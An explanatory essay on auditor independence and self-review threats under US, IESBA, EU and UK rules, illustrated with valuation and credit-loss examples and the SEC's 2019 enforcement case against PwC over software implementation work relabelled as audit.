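Suppose a company buys a competitor, along with its customer contracts. It has to record the contracts as an asset and write them off over ten years. The valuation arm of the company's audit firm values them at $120 million, so the company deducts $12 million from its profit each year. A valuer with no connection to the firm would have valued them at $200 million, making the deduction $20 million a year.

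The whole gap could come from an estimate of how many customers will leave. Suppose the contracts will bring in $39 million in the first year, and the valuer counts ten years of income and discounts it by 10% a year because later money is worth less. The contracts are then worth about $200 million if 5% of the customers leave each year, but about $120 million if a little over a fifth do.

The company's managers may well prefer the lower figure. The company records the other $80 million as goodwill, the part of the purchase price that it cannot assign to any particular asset. A US-listed company does not write off goodwill each year, but reduces it only if the goodwill loses value. Valuing the contracts at $120 million therefore adds $8 million to the company's reported pre-tax profit in each of the ten years.

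At the end of the first year, the audit team has to test the $120 million figure. Normally it would ask the firm's valuation specialists whether the company is likely to lose a fifth of these customers every year. But those specialists, or their immediate colleagues, made the estimate, and they may sincerely think it is right. If the team disagrees, it has to tell the client that the valuation it bought from the firm was $80 million too low and that this year's profit must fall by $8 million. The client may want its fee back. If the firm says nothing and the error is discovered later, shareholders may sue over the audit.

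The SEC's rule prevents this situation by barring the auditor from doing the valuation. The ban would apply even if $120 million had been correct, or if the company were so large that $8 million hardly mattered. One drawback is that the client has to pay a second firm, which may know less about its business.

An auditor may still have its own specialist check someone else's valuation, and the SEC thought this might improve the audit. But the client or its valuer must supply the expertise behind the recorded figure. That condition could be hard to apply if the outside valuer said $120 million, the auditor's specialist said $200 million, and the client copied the second number into its accounts. The audit firm would then be auditing its own specialist's figure for the next nine years. Similarly, the firm's actuaries may check the client's estimate and explain the available methods and assumptions,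 but may not produce the estimate.

Because the contracts stay in the accounts for ten years, the valuation could also be a problem if the company later hired the firm that did it as its auditor. The SEC staff let a new auditor remain independent despite such work if the firm finished it before its appointment and the work related only to a year that another firm had audited. The valuation would presumably fail the second condition, since it determines the write-off in every later year. The staff gave a similar answer about a financial system that a firm helped design before becoming the auditor but that the client started using only afterwards.

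### People who change sides

The bans on services apply to firms, but people can also move between the audit firm and the client. When an auditor becomes the client's finance director, former colleagues have to judge their work. Those colleagues may trust it too much, and the director will know which figures they usually test and how large an error they are likely to overlook.

The Independence Standards Board, a private body that set rules for auditors of public companies from 1997 to 2001, considered a compulsory waiting period for auditors who go to work for a client. It decided instead that the audit firm could keep the audit if it took steps that effectively removed the risk to its independence. Congress later imposed a waiting period in section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive, controller, chief financial officer or chief accounting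 officer worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit during the year before the current audit began. An auditor may still take one of these jobs within that year, but the company must then find another audit firm.

The SEC extended the rule to anyone in a position to influence the financial statements, including directors, the treasurer and the general counsel. But it exempted people who had worked on the audit for ten hours or less, such as a junior employee who spends one day watching a stock count. The SEC made clear in a footnote that this exemption does not cover the lead partner or the partner who reviews the lead partner's work.

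The "one year" is measured by the company's annual report filings, not by the calendar. For this purpose, each audit runs from the day after the company files one annual report to the day it files the next. In the SEC's example, a company files its reports on 15 March 2003, 5 April 2004 and 10 March 2005, so the audit of its 2003 accounts runs from 16 March 2003 to 5 April 2004. Anyone who worked on that audit for long enough to count has to wait until 11 March 2005 to take a senior finance job at the company, or the firm will lose the audit.

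The wait can vary a great deal because the SEC wanted the firm to complete one full annual audit after the person left the team. An auditor whose last day on the job was 24 March 2003 could not join the company until 11 March 2005, almost two years later. A lead partner who finished on 5 April 2004 could join on the same date, after only eleven months. If the partner had worked one day longer, that day would have fallen into the next audit and postponed the move to 31 March 2006.

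There are exceptions for mergers that nobody had in mind when the person took the job, and for emergencies in which the audit committee decides that the appointment is in investors' interests. A separate rule, with no time limit, bars the audit firm's former partners and professional staff in accounting or financial reporting jobs at a client from having any influence over the firm's operations or any capital in it. The firm may pay them only a fixed, fully funded pension, with a narrow exception for some employees who left long ago. Otherwise, the person preparing the accounts would have a financial interest in the firm that audits them.

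Moves in the other direction, from client to audit firm, create a more direct self-review threat, because a client's former bookkeeper could end up auditing his or her own entries. Andersen, for example, had hired many of Enron's internal auditors. Under the SEC's Rule 2-01, a firm is not independent if a former officer, director or employee of the client takes part in, or is in a position to influence, the audit of any period in which that person worked there. Someone who leaves the client in June 2025 must therefore stay out of the audit of the 2025 accounts, but the SEC sets no fixed waiting period after that.

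The international code has a similar rule on recent service with a client. It bars people from the audit team if, during the period the audit report covers, they were directors or officers of the client, or employees with significant influence over its accounting records or financial statements. The American rule is broader. It covers every former employee, however junior, and also applies to people outside the team who could influence the audit. For service before the period covered by the report, the international code requires the firm to assess the threat, for example when the team will have to evaluate a decision that the new colleague made while at the client. A rule tied only to accounting periods could miss such cases, because an estimate from 2025 may still be in the accounts in 2028, when the person who made it may be auditing them.

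### What the ban leaves in place

Tax work is the clearest exception to the principle that auditors should not audit their own work. A company's tax charge is part of its accounts, so an auditor who planned the client's taxes has to judge whether the plan will survive a challenge from the tax authorities. In 2003 the SEC nevertheless confirmed its long-standing view that auditors could prepare clients' returns and give them tax advice. It pointed out that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may examine any return, and that accounting firms had always done many kinds of tax work. The first reason is only partly convincing, because the IRS may do so long after investors have relied on the accounts. The SEC barred auditors from representing clients in tax court, and it told audit committees to look carefully at any deal recommended by the auditor whose only purpose might be to avoid tax.

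The list also doesn't clearly cover accounting advice on planned deals, such as the advice Andersen gave on the Raptors. Companies still design deals around their accounting. Hohl said in July 2026 that his staff had been receiving consultations about structured transactions meant to achieve "a particular accounting outcome", according to the Center for Audit Quality.

A firm that sells only audits still has an interest in defending its earlier opinions. Suppose an outside valuer had put the customer contracts at $120 million and the audit team had accepted the figure for three years. In the fourth year, the team finds that the company's records had shown all along that only 5% of customers were leaving. To correct the mistake, it has to tell the client that profits were $8 million too high in each of those years and that the firm was wrong to approve them. The firm has provided no banned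 service, but it has much the same reasons not to notice or report the error.

American law mainly addresses this by requiring a change of the partners in charge. Under section 203 of the Act, the lead partner and the reviewing partner must step down after five years in a row. The profession's earlier rule required only the lead partner to step down, after seven years. The SEC also requires both partners to then stay off the audit for five years, so that it gets a "fresh look". Other partners with significant responsibility for the audit may serve for seven years and must then stay off it for two.

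The SEC had wanted to apply the five-year limit to nearly every partner on the team. One commenter calculated that a single multinational client would then have to replace 181 partners in 88 countries. The final rule covers partners who work on the parent company's audit, and the lead partner at any subsidiary with at least 20% of the group's assets or revenue. Firms with fewer than five public audit clients and fewer than ten partners are exempt if the PCAOB reviews those audits at least once every three years.

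Rotation does less about self-review than about partners who have grown too close to a client's managers. Partners in a firm's national office, who advise audit teams on difficult accounting questions, do not have to rotate, because the SEC reasoned that they do not build relationships with clients. But one of them may have given the advice that a new lead partner now doubts, and may still be there to defend it. The SEC also allowed a partner to spend two years in a less senior role on a client's audit, to learn about the business, before leading the audit for five. That partner may have helped to make the judgment that now needs a fresh look.

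Even a partner new to the client works for the firm that signed the earlier opinions and would face any lawsuit over them. Some commenters therefore told the SEC that only a change of firm would bring a fresh look. Others replied that a new firm would know too little about the company and that audits would get worse. In the 2002 Act, Congress had asked for a study of compulsory firm rotation, and the SEC did not go beyond that. Its rule still requires companies to change partners but lets them keep the same audit firm indefinitely.

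## How the international ethics code tests for self-review

While American law starts from a list of services, the international code, written by IESBA, starts from the threats and requires accountants to look for them in any arrangement, including ones that no rule mentions. This is partly meant to deter accountants from assuming that anything the code doesn't forbid is allowed. IESBA says the economies that adopt, use or refer to the code include 18 of the G20.

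### The general method

The code requires accountants to identify threats, evaluate them and address any that are not at an "acceptable level". A threat is at an acceptable level if a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that the accountant can still meet the profession's principles, such as objectivity. This imaginary person weighs everything the accountant knew or should have known, and must understand the issue but need not be an accountant.

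ICAEW's edition of the code lists factors for an audit firm to consider when it wants to sell a client another service. They include how subjective the resulting figures are, how far the audit will rely on them, how well the client's own staff understand the work, and the fee. The firm also has to consider the combined effect of several services. IESBA's *Revised Non-Assurance Services Provisions of the Code* (2022), a set of staff answers to common questions, describes a firm that develops a system for checking the quality of spare parts in one of a client's business units. If the firm later does the same for all the other units, it has to evaluate both jobs again, because its fees and its contact with the client's managers have grown.

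The firm can address a threat by removing the circumstances that create it, applying a safeguard, or turning down the work. A safeguard is an action by the accountant that reduces the threat to an acceptable level. Inspection by a regulator is not a safeguard, but the firm may consider it when evaluating the threat. The usual safeguards against self-review are to have people outside the audit team provide the service, or to have someone who took no part in the service review the service or the related audit work. The furnace case already had the first safeguard, because the bookkeeper and the auditor were different people.

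### The ban for public interest entities

Until 2021, firms could sell many services to listed companies they audited if they used safeguards. IESBA banned some services, but several of the bans applied only if the effect on the accounts was material. IESBA's *Non-Assurance Services (NAS)* (2021), a table comparing the old and new wording, shows that the old code treated a client's status as a public interest entity as just one factor that might make a threat seem more serious.

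In April 2021, IESBA revised its code to treat a self-review threat at a public interest entity as one that no safeguard can reduce to an acceptable level, so the firm has to refuse the work. The change applied to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2022.

IESBA also wrote a test for whether the threat exists. It is in paragraph R600.15 of the current edition, but was R600.14 in 2021, before later additions moved the numbers. Before providing a service, the firm has to evaluate whether there is a risk that:

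- (a) the results will form part of or affect the client's accounting records, its internal controls over financial reporting, or the financial statements the firm will audit; and
- (b) during that audit, the audit team will evaluate or rely on judgments the firm made, or activities it performed, when providing the service.

Firms have to run this test for every audit client, but only at a public interest entity does a positive result ban the service.

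Both risks have to be present. One of the staff's examples shows what part (b) adds, even though auditors examine whatever goes into the accounts. A firm is generally allowed to advise a client on how to save money by closing a factory. The closure will affect the accounts, for example through redundancy pay. The staff see no self-review threat, presumably because the audit team will check the client's estimate of those costs and will not have to judge whether closing the factory was a good idea. If the firm also estimates the costs that the client will record, the team has to check its own firm's figures, so the service is banned.

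IESBA's staff explained that the board banned services that "might" create a self-review threat, rather than those that "will", because a firm could wrongly conclude that no threat would arise. A firm therefore can't justify providing such a service by saying the risk is remote. Walker (2021), in *NZAuASB Board Meeting Summary Paper*, written for New Zealand's auditing standards board, called this a "very low threshold".

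The size of the figures makes no difference either. The staff rejected the argument that part (b) does not apply to work too minor for the audit team to look at, because a firm arguing this would be deciding in advance what its own audit will cover. They also said the firm must plan the audit as if the other service did not exist. The SEC's staff used similar reasoning to stop auditors from keeping the books of a client's small subsidiaries.

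IESBA bases the stricter treatment on outsiders' higher expectations, and Walker likewise wrote that the change was meant to address concerns about perception. This is a reasonable ground for a stricter rule, but it does not explain why safeguards should stop working. A colleague's mistake is no harder to see when the client is listed on a stock exchange, so if a separate reviewer can reduce the threat at a family firm, the same reviewer would presumably reduce it somewhat at a bank. The ban makes more sense as a decision that this reduction is not enough when thousands of investors and depositors rely on the audit.

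### Advice that comes out of the audit

Auditors often tell clients how to correct their accounts. If an auditor says an allowance for bad debts is £2 million too low and the client corrects it, the auditor will later examine a figure it suggested. This meets both parts of the test, but banning such advice would make no sense, because the auditor would have to keep quiet about errors or refuse to examine the corrections.

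IESBA therefore made an exception, now in paragraph R600.18, for advice on information or matters "arising in the course of an audit". The auditor may propose corrections, recommend better controls, and advise on accounting standards and disclosures. It must not make management's decisions, and it must address any threats the advice creates, with the express exception of self-review. IESBA thus accepts that some self-review will remain. The SEC reached a similar result in 2003, when it argued that recommending a control leaves the decision to management.

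Advice on matters that arise outside the audit has to pass the ordinary test, and more detail makes it more likely to fail. IESBA's staff say that a firm may generally advise a client on how to comply with a law, but detailed advice on designing the client's compliance processes may be banned if the audit team might review it. Similarly, a firm may have to turn down a request to advise a listed company on switching to different accounting standards if the advice includes estimates of how particular lines in the accounts will change.

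Andersen's work on Enron's Raptors would probably have failed this test. Andersen advised on whether Enron could leave Talon out of its accounts, and its audit team later had to judge the same question. Andersen might have claimed the exception, since IESBA lists advice on accounting standards as an example of what it covers. But Andersen billed separately for helping to create the structures, and a deal that doesn't exist yet is hard to describe as a matter arising during an audit. IESBA also counts advice on structuring deals as a corporate finance service, which a firm may not provide to a public interest entity if the service might create a self-review threat.

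### Tax advice

Like American law, the international code lets auditors give much tax advice that they may later have to judge. Under paragraph 604.12 A2, tax advice creates no self-review threat if a tax authority or other precedent supports it, if it follows an established practice that the tax authority has not challenged, or if the firm is confident that the legal basis for the advice is "likely to prevail".

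The first two conditions depend on something outside the firm, but the third depends on the firm's confidence in its own advice. A firm that doesn't notice its mistakes will be just as confident as one that has made none. IESBA's staff say that the firm needs a high level of confidence and a "robust rationale", but nobody outside the firm has to agree. IESBA is stricter about valuations done for tax purposes. These are exempt from the ban only if the assumptions are widely accepted or set by law, or if the methods are standard and a tax authority or similar body will review the result.

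The staff defend the exemption by saying that many countries regard tax advice from accountants as in the public interest, and that most of it applies settled law to the client's circumstances. That may be true of most advice, but the advice most likely to be wrong goes beyond settled law. An auditor still may not calculate the tax figures that go into a public interest entity's accounts, or give any audit client tax advice that works only under an accounting treatment the audit team doubts is right.

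### What smaller clients may still buy

For a client that is not a public interest entity, if a service meets both parts of the test, the firm only has to evaluate the threat and address it if necessary. The firm may sell such a client internal audit work, computer systems or tax calculations if a safeguard is enough to address the threat. The safeguard is often to have people outside the audit team do the work. The firm is still barred from making management's decisions.

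The code allows bookkeeping if it is "routine or mechanical", which means the client has made any judgments and the firm needs little or no judgment of its own. The firm may calculate depreciation, for example, if the client has decided how long each asset will last. It may also enter transactions in the ledger after the client has chosen the account for each one, and prepare financial statements from totals the client has approved.

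The bookkeeper in the furnace case broke this rule. Whether to record a bill as a repair or as new equipment is a management decision, so the firm was not allowed to make it, even for a small manufacturer. If the owner had classified the bill as equipment and the bookkeeper had only entered it, the firm could have kept the books and audited them, with a safeguard. The accounts would still have been wrong by $180,000, but the audit team would have been checking the owner's judgment rather than the firm's own.

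IESBA also bans valuations for smaller clients if they involve significant subjectivity and have a material effect on the accounts. A valuation is unlikely to be very subjective if the law or accepted standards determine the assumptions or methods, so that two valuers would probably reach similar results. Valuing the customer contracts that could be worth either $120 million or $200 million would clearly be banned.

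### Selling a tool instead of a service

Accounting firms increasingly sell software that does what their staff used to do. IESBA revised the code to deal with these sales, effective for audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2024. Under what is now paragraph 600.6, the rules on services apply when a firm uses technology to provide a service, and also when it sells, resells or licenses technology that results in the firm providing one. The rules can therefore apply even if the firm describes the software as a product.

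The paragraph also covers indirect sales. If a firm licenses payroll software to an outside company that uses it to run the payroll of one of the firm's audit clients, the firm has to consider whether it is providing a payroll service to that client. The firm also cannot avoid the rules by naming a different entity as the customer when this does not reflect the real arrangement. IESBA's staff said in 2022 that doing so would breach the principle of integrity.

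Installing another company's accounting package for an audit client used to be acceptable in many cases if the package needed little customisation. The current code lists installing accounting software, "whether or not it was developed by the firm", as an example of work that creates a self-review threat when the software affects the accounts or the controls over them. A firm that holds the only complete copy of a client's records, or provides the client's backup service, takes on a management responsibility, which the code prohibits for all audit clients.

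Automation also makes it harder to say what is routine. Software can post thousands of invoices without anyone at the firm looking at them, but it may be applying rules that the firm's accountants wrote. Firms have to consider whether the technology relies on their expertise or judgment. This is more difficult to judge when the software keeps changing after the client buys it. In July, IESBA (2026) published staff guidance on traits of new technologies that may create or amplify ethical threats. These traits include opacity, continual adaptation and results that vary from one run to the next. The next publication in the series will cover AI.

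### A credit-loss model, worked through

Lenders have to record some of the losses they expect on their loans before borrowers default. Suppose an audit firm designs a model that estimates these losses for a client with £1 billion of loans. The model multiplies the amount lent by the share of loans likely to default and by the share of each defaulted loan that the lender will lose.

The firm's modellers assume that the lender will lose 40% of each loan that defaults. If 1.5% of the loans default, that is £15 million of loans and an expected loss of £6 million. If 2% default, it is £20 million of loans and an expected loss of £8 million. The half-point difference therefore changes the lender's profit by £2 million when it records the estimate. If the lender makes about £10 million a year before tax, £2 million is a fifth of its profit. Auditors often treat anything over about 5% of pre-tax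 profit as material, which here would be £500,000.

The modellers choose 1.5%, based on several good years. At year end, the audit team sees that more borrowers are falling behind and has to decide whether 1.5% is still reasonable. If not, it would have to tell the client that its colleagues' model had overstated profit by £2 million.

If the client is a listed bank, the model's results go into the accounts, so the service meets part (a) of the test. The audit team will evaluate the firm's choice of default rate, so it also meets part (b). The firm has to turn down the work, even if it would use a separate team of modellers or can show that £2 million is trivial for a very large bank. It also cannot license the model to the bank as software.

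The audit team can still help the bank. If the bank's own staff build a model with a default rate of 1.5%, the auditor may tell them that the evidence supports 2% and propose a £2 million correction. It may also recommend improvements to the model. The bank has to decide what to do and carry out the work, because an auditor that rewrites the model is designing one.

The result is less clear for a small private lender with the same £1 billion of loans, funded by a few investors instead of depositors. This lender is not a public interest entity, so the self-review threat does not automatically rule out the work. But IESBA defines a valuation as making assumptions about the future and applying a method to calculate a value. A model that includes the firm's own estimate of the default rate seems to fit this definition, even if the lender's staff run it. Competent modellers could choose rates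 anywhere from 1.5% to 2%, and the difference is material, so the firm would probably have to refuse this client too. A smaller loan book would not change this much, because the lender's profit would shrink along with the losses.

The private lender can buy a narrower service. If its own credit staff choose the method, the default rate and the 40% loss, the firm may write the software that does the calculation. This still creates a self-review threat, because the audit team could miss a mistake in the software. The firm can address the threat by having people outside the audit team write the software, provided the lender takes responsibility for the system and runs it.

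If the lender later lists its shares, the firm must stop any work on the software that an auditor may not do for a listed company, and must do so before the listing if possible. The firm and the lender's directors must also deal with any remaining threat from the earlier work, for example by having another firm redo part of it.

### The European Union's list

EU Regulation 537/2014, which has applied since June 2016, lists services that auditors may not provide to public interest entities. These include bookkeeping, payroll, valuations, internal audit, tax advice, and the design of financial controls or financial computer systems. An auditor may generally provide other services if the client's audit committee approves, but total fees for them may not exceed 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years. This cap addresses the self-interest threat more than the self-review threat.

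Most of the bans run from the start of the year under audit until the auditor signs the report. The ban on designing controls and systems begins one year earlier, so a firm that audits a bank's 2027 accounts must not have designed the bank's credit-loss system since the start of 2026.

The extra year is easy to check, but the problem can last longer. A system designed in late 2025 may still be producing the bank's figures in 2030. The IESBA code has no fixed look-back year for this work. A firm that did such work before its appointment must have stopped, and must deal with any remaining threat. That rule could cover the older system, but applying it requires more judgment.

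Member states may add services to the list. They may also exempt valuations and most of the tax services on it if the effect on the accounts is immaterial or only indirect, and if the auditor explains its estimate of the effect to the audit committee. So the same valuation can be legal in one country and banned in another. Germany had allowed this exemption but withdrew it in its Financial Market Integrity Strengthening Act of 2021, after the payments company Wirecard collapsed. The exemption does not cover the design of financial systems, so no member state can use it to let an auditor design a bank's credit-loss system.

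The regulation also requires public interest entities to change their audit firm, normally after ten years, though countries may allow longer. A new firm has no earlier opinions of its own to defend, so this requirement partly addresses a problem that American law leaves unsolved.

### Britain's list of permitted services

Since a revision published in 2019, the Ethical Standard of the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) has listed the services that the auditor of a public interest entity may provide and prohibited all others. The permitted services are mostly those that law or regulation requires, or that are closely related to an audit, such as reviewing half-year accounts or reporting on a share prospectus. The FRC kept this approach in the 2024 edition.

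The UK definition covers fewer companies than the international one. According to ICAEW's *Provision of non-assurance services to an audit client* (2025), it covers companies with securities on a UK regulated market, as well as banks and insurers. A company whose shares trade only on AIM, London's market for smaller companies, falls outside it because AIM is not a regulated market. But the UK rules for other companies can also be stricter than IESBA's. The FRC bars an auditor from designing a computer system for any client if the system is important to a significant part of the client's accounts and the audit will rely on it heavily. This could prevent the private lender from buying even the narrower service from its auditor.

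The three sets of rules lead to different results for the same work:

| Service an auditor offers a listed company | International code | EU regulation | UK standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing a credit-loss model | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Valuing an asset too small to matter to the accounts | Banned | Banned unless the country allows it | Banned |
| Tax advice that the firm is confident is likely to prevail | Allowed if other threats are acceptable | Banned unless the country allows it and the effect is immaterial or indirect | Banned |
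| Advising on the layout of a warehouse | Allowed if other threats are acceptable | Allowed within the fee cap | Banned |

### A principle or a list

IESBA's main argument for a principle is that nobody can write a complete list, because business practices and technology keep changing. For example, the list that the SEC proposed in June 2000 did not plainly cover Andersen's advice on the Raptors, but the two-part test would have applied to it without anyone having to foresee the scheme. A credit-loss model sold as a subscription raises the same problem. A list can include the design of financial systems, but someone then has to decide whether a subscription counts as design.

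Critics usually object that a principle is harder to apply. The Institute of Singapore Chartered Accountants (ISCA) told IESBA that the criteria in its draft were "not sufficiently clear and may likely be misinterpreted". ISCA also pointed out that the definition of a self-review threat already requires judgment. IESBA's low threshold partly addresses this objection, because firms no longer have to estimate how serious the threat is. But firms can still disagree about whether advice is general or detailed, or whether a matter arose in the course of the audit.

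Australia's experience suggests that politicians prefer an explicit list of banned services, which a parliamentary inquiry there recommended. Australia's accounting ethics standard-setter, APESB (2020), said that IESBA's proposed ban would help meet this recommendation. It also warned that if the new rules were not clear and enforceable, the government would probably ask it for stricter ones.

The international code combines the two approaches. *Summary of Prohibitions in the IESBA Code Applicable to Audits of PIEs* (2024), from South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, lists services such as internal audit and computer systems work that are banned if they might create a self-review threat. It lists bookkeeping separately because the code bans it for public interest entities without that test. Firms therefore have to use judgment about the other services but not about bookkeeping, the most obvious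 case.

A list of permitted services, like the UK's, also covers schemes that nobody foresaw, since a new service is banned until the regulator adds it to the list. It leaves firms little room to argue, but it also bans harmless work, so a British listed company has to buy even warehouse advice from a firm other than its auditor. This costs little if there are plenty of other advisers, and more if only a few firms have the necessary skills and one of them is already the auditor.

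The principle is weakest on tax, where IESBA lets a firm decide whether there is a threat based on how confident it is in its own advice. A list of banned services that included tax advice would not have this gap. For most other services, the two-part test seems better than a list, because it is based on the reason for the ban and still applies when a service is renamed. But the firm that hopes to sell the service applies the test first. If the client is a public interest entity, its directors must then agree with the firm's conclusion before the work begins.

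## Audit committee approval and the PwC software case

Even a service that the law allows an auditor to provide needs the client's approval, which in the United States comes from the audit committee. The committee cannot make a banned service legal by approving it, but it can refuse a permitted service that would bring the auditor too close to management, or notice that a service the firm calls permitted is actually banned. To do either, it has to know what work the firm's staff will do.

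### What the committee approves

Section 202 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (15 U.S.C. § 78j–1) requires a company's audit committee to approve all of the auditor's work in advance, including the audit itself. The committee may let one or more of its independent members give approvals, but they must present their decisions to the full committee at its scheduled meetings. Minor non-audit services are exempt from advance approval if the company did not recognise them as non-audit services when it ordered them, they total no more than 5% of what the company pays the auditor that year, and the committee approves them before the audit ends.

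Congress also tried to keep the committee independent of management. Its members may not take consulting or advisory fees from the company, and the committee can hire its own lawyers and other advisers at the company's expense. But its members are part-time directors, and they usually hear about a proposed service from the firm that wants to sell it or the managers who want to buy it.

A committee may approve each job separately or adopt a policy that approves certain services in advance. Under SEC staff guidance, a policy that approves "tax compliance services" is too broad, and a spending limit alone is not enough. A policy is too vague if a manager has to judge whether a proposed job fits it, because the manager is then making the committee's decision. A committee that receives a list of services on a cover sheet must also receive detailed documents about each one. Committees may have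 been getting much less. In a small 2005 survey, *Pre-Approval Policies of Non-Audit Services*, 19 of 21 respondents said the committee usually received just a general description.

In 2007 the PCAOB adopted a stricter procedure for non-audit services related to internal control over financial reporting. Rule 3525, in the PCAOB's *Section 3. Auditing and Related Professional Practice Standards*, requires a firm seeking approval for such a service to:

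- describe the scope of the service to the audit committee in writing;
- discuss with the committee how the service might affect the firm's independence; and
- document the substance of that discussion.

*Audit Committee Must Pre-Approve Non-Audit Internal Control Services* (Hamilton, 2007) describes the rule's purpose as giving committees the information they need to decide. A note to the rule reminds firms that an auditor who designed or implemented a client's internal control would not be independent. Rule 3524 requires a similar procedure for tax services, and the firm must also disclose its fee structure and any side agreements or referral fees. Under Rule 3526, the firm must tell the committee at least once a year about every relationship that might reasonably bear on its independence, and confirm in writing that it is independent.

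Investors see much less than the audit committee does. Companies must disclose the committee's approvals of non-audit services in their periodic reports, and the SEC's 2003 rules expanded the required disclosures about the auditor's fees and services, according to the legal website FindLaw. Companies now report audit, audit-related, tax and other fees separately, which partly answers the complaint that the 2000 rule lumped tax work together with consulting. But these figures depend on how the work is classified. If a firm and its client treat a consulting job as part of the audit, investors will see only a slightly larger audit fee.

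Under PCAOB standards, each firm must also have a quality control system that gives reasonable assurance that its staff are independent of their audit clients. In 2014, PwC's system included a group called Risk Assurance Independence, which reviewed services proposed by one of the firm's business units and was part of that unit. Difficult questions could go to a national independence office.

### Consent under the international code

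Under the international code, a firm that audits a public interest entity must get agreement from the people who oversee the entity, usually the directors or their audit committee, before accepting other work for it or for a company that controls it or is controlled by it. The firm must tell them that the code does not prohibit the service and that any threat to independence is, or will be, at an acceptable level. It may go ahead only if they agree to both the service and the firm's conclusion about independence.

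IESBA suggests what the firm might tell the directors, including the nature and scope of the work, the fee, the reasons for thinking any threat acceptable, and the combined effect of several services. The directors may instead agree to a general policy under which some services need no specific approval. If the law or a duty of confidentiality prevents the firm from describing the service fully, it may give what information it can and proceed as long as the directors do not disagree with its conclusion, though they will have little information with which to judge it.

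Requiring directors to agree with the firm's reasoning makes it harder for them to approve a service without thinking about independence. But the firm still supplies both the reasoning and the description of the service. Directors might catch an honest mistake in the reasoning, but they probably would not detect a false description unless they asked somebody else.

### The first project: software to monitor controls

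On 23 September 2019, the SEC (2019) issued an order against PwC over work it did for audit clients between 2013 and 2016. PwC settled without admitting or denying the findings, so the account below is the SEC's, and no court has tested it.

The main client, which the SEC did not name, was a multinational technology company listed on Nasdaq. It wanted governance, risk and compliance (GRC) software, which helps a company monitor its controls over financial reporting. One use of such software is to check which employees have access to which financial functions, so that, for example, nobody can both add a new supplier to the system and approve payments to that supplier.

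In April 2014, the client's head of internal audit asked Brandon Sprankle of PwC whether the firm could propose to implement the software, and whether this would affect its independence as auditor. Sprankle replied that "we are absolutely permitted to implement so there will be no issues". He knew that PwC's own policies did not allow it. Sprankle did not become a partner until 1 July, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Brandon Sprankle, CPA* (2019), a separate order that he also settled without admitting or denying the findings.

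PwC's proposal, sent in May, offered "assistance with implementing" the software, including testing how it worked with the client's other systems, helping to decide its security settings and training staff to use it. The client had asked several outside companies to bid because, as PwC knew, it lacked the expertise to do the work itself. The client chose PwC in early June. PwC was then auditing the client's 2014 accounts and its internal control over financial reporting, and Sprankle was on the audit team as an information technology specialist. The firm was also doing extra audit work on 2011 and 2012 because of earlier errors in the client's accounts.

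Sprankle then drafted an engagement letter, the contract that sets out what a firm will do, and sent it to PwC's independence reviewers. The letter described the job as assessing various areas and giving observations and recommendations. When the client's head of internal audit saw the draft, he objected that this was an "implementation project that's been outsourced" to PwC. After meeting Sprankle, the head of internal audit understood that PwC would do most of the design and implementation and manage the project. The final letter still described assessments and high-level recommendations.

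PwC's staff were more candid among themselves. In July, a manager wrote to Sprankle, "We will now implement GRC". The project's opening presentation in August listed implementation as the project's goal, and another manager told a junior colleague to start immediately on a document explaining how to build the software's rules. From August to mid-October, PwC ran the project, did much of the design, configured the software on a test server and directed its transfer to the client's live system.

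The client had to approve the work, and one of its employees entered the settings on the live system, but a PwC employee told him what to do. The client's senior manager for IT in internal audit said that the company had little involvement in the design and allowed PwC "to make those decisions for us".

The audit committee knew almost nothing about the project. When PwC asked the committee to approve it, the only written description PwC provided was the project's title, which did not meet Rule 3525.

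### The second project: consulting relabelled as audit work

Around the same time, Sprankle negotiated another job for the same client. The client was upgrading the software that ran its accounting, purchasing and manufacturing, and PwC was to work with the client's internal auditors to assess the new system before it went live and recommend improvements.

On 5 June, the audit committee approved up to $290,000 for the job as "non-audit consulting", although PwC's reviewers had not yet cleared it. The reviewers noticed that, under the draft letter, the client's internal auditors would contribute 1,000 hours. This looked to them like banned internal audit work, shared with the client. On 19 June, they told Sprankle's team to stop using the client's internal auditors or ask the national independence office for a formal ruling.

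Sprankle instead rewrote the job as audit procedures and told a colleague that if they turned the consulting contract into an addendum to the audit contract, "we will be fine". The reviewers approved the new version without further questions, although they knew the same job had just changed from consulting to audit work without explanation.

The client's head of internal audit signed the addendum on 9 July. Nobody told the audit committee, which should have approved any change to the audit contract. A week later, the client told PwC that the new system would not go live until its 2016 financial year. The client would not use the system to produce its 2014 accounts, so the job could not have been part of that year's audit. The contract also let the client decide what PwC would examine, which is the auditor's decision in an audit. PwC started work anyway and billed more than $70,000 by the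 end of September.

Some of PwC's work was of no use to its own audit. It wrote test programmes that the client's internal auditors used the following year. It also gave the client its in-house guides to settings and configurations, so that the client could build them into the new system. If PwC had still been the auditor when the system went live, it might have tested controls based on its own guides.

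The PCAOB raised concerns about the monitoring software in the autumn, and in late October PwC stopped work on the second project. In early November, PwC and the client asked to consult the SEC's chief accountant. On 13 November, with those concerns still unresolved, PwC signed an audit report stating that it was independent.

### The other clients and the settlement

The SEC found violations in 19 engagements for 15 clients. Only the technology company's case involved findings that PwC had provided banned services. For all 15 clients, the SEC found that PwC had failed to follow Rule 3525, and it described three of the other cases in some detail:

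- **Issuer B.** PwC did a similar monitoring software project from March to November 2014. It stopped because of its own concern that the work might amount to banned design and implementation, and it returned the fees.
- **Issuer C.** Between 2013 and 2015, PwC told the audit committee that its work on several planned software systems was part of the audit. For one of them, PwC's own audit papers recorded that the system would not be running during the year under audit.
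- **Issuer D.** PwC began work on security controls in January 2015 without asking the audit committee. When it signed the contract for that year's audit in May, it included this work and billed it as auditing. The audit plan said the work was "strictly limited" to what the audit required.

PwC agreed to give up $3.8 million in fees, plus about $600,000 in interest, and to pay a $3.5 million penalty. The SEC (2019) put the total at more than $7.9 million. Sprankle paid $25,000 and lost the right to practise before the SEC, but could apply for reinstatement after four years. PwC said it was "pleased to have resolved this matter" and was adding controls, according to Accounting Today's *PwC to pay $7.9M for violating auditor independence rules and professional misconduct*.

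Because PwC was not independent, the technology company had also broken its own duty to file independently audited accounts, possibly without knowing it. The law firm blog Cooley PubCo warned that a company in this position may have to pay another firm to repeat the audit.

None of the SEC's findings concerned an error in anyone's accounts. The technology company did not use the monitoring software to prepare its 2014 accounts, so the self-review would have begun later, when the audit team tested controls that relied on the software. If PwC had configured the software so that one employee could both add suppliers and pay them, the audit team would have had to report a weakness in a project run by one of its own members.

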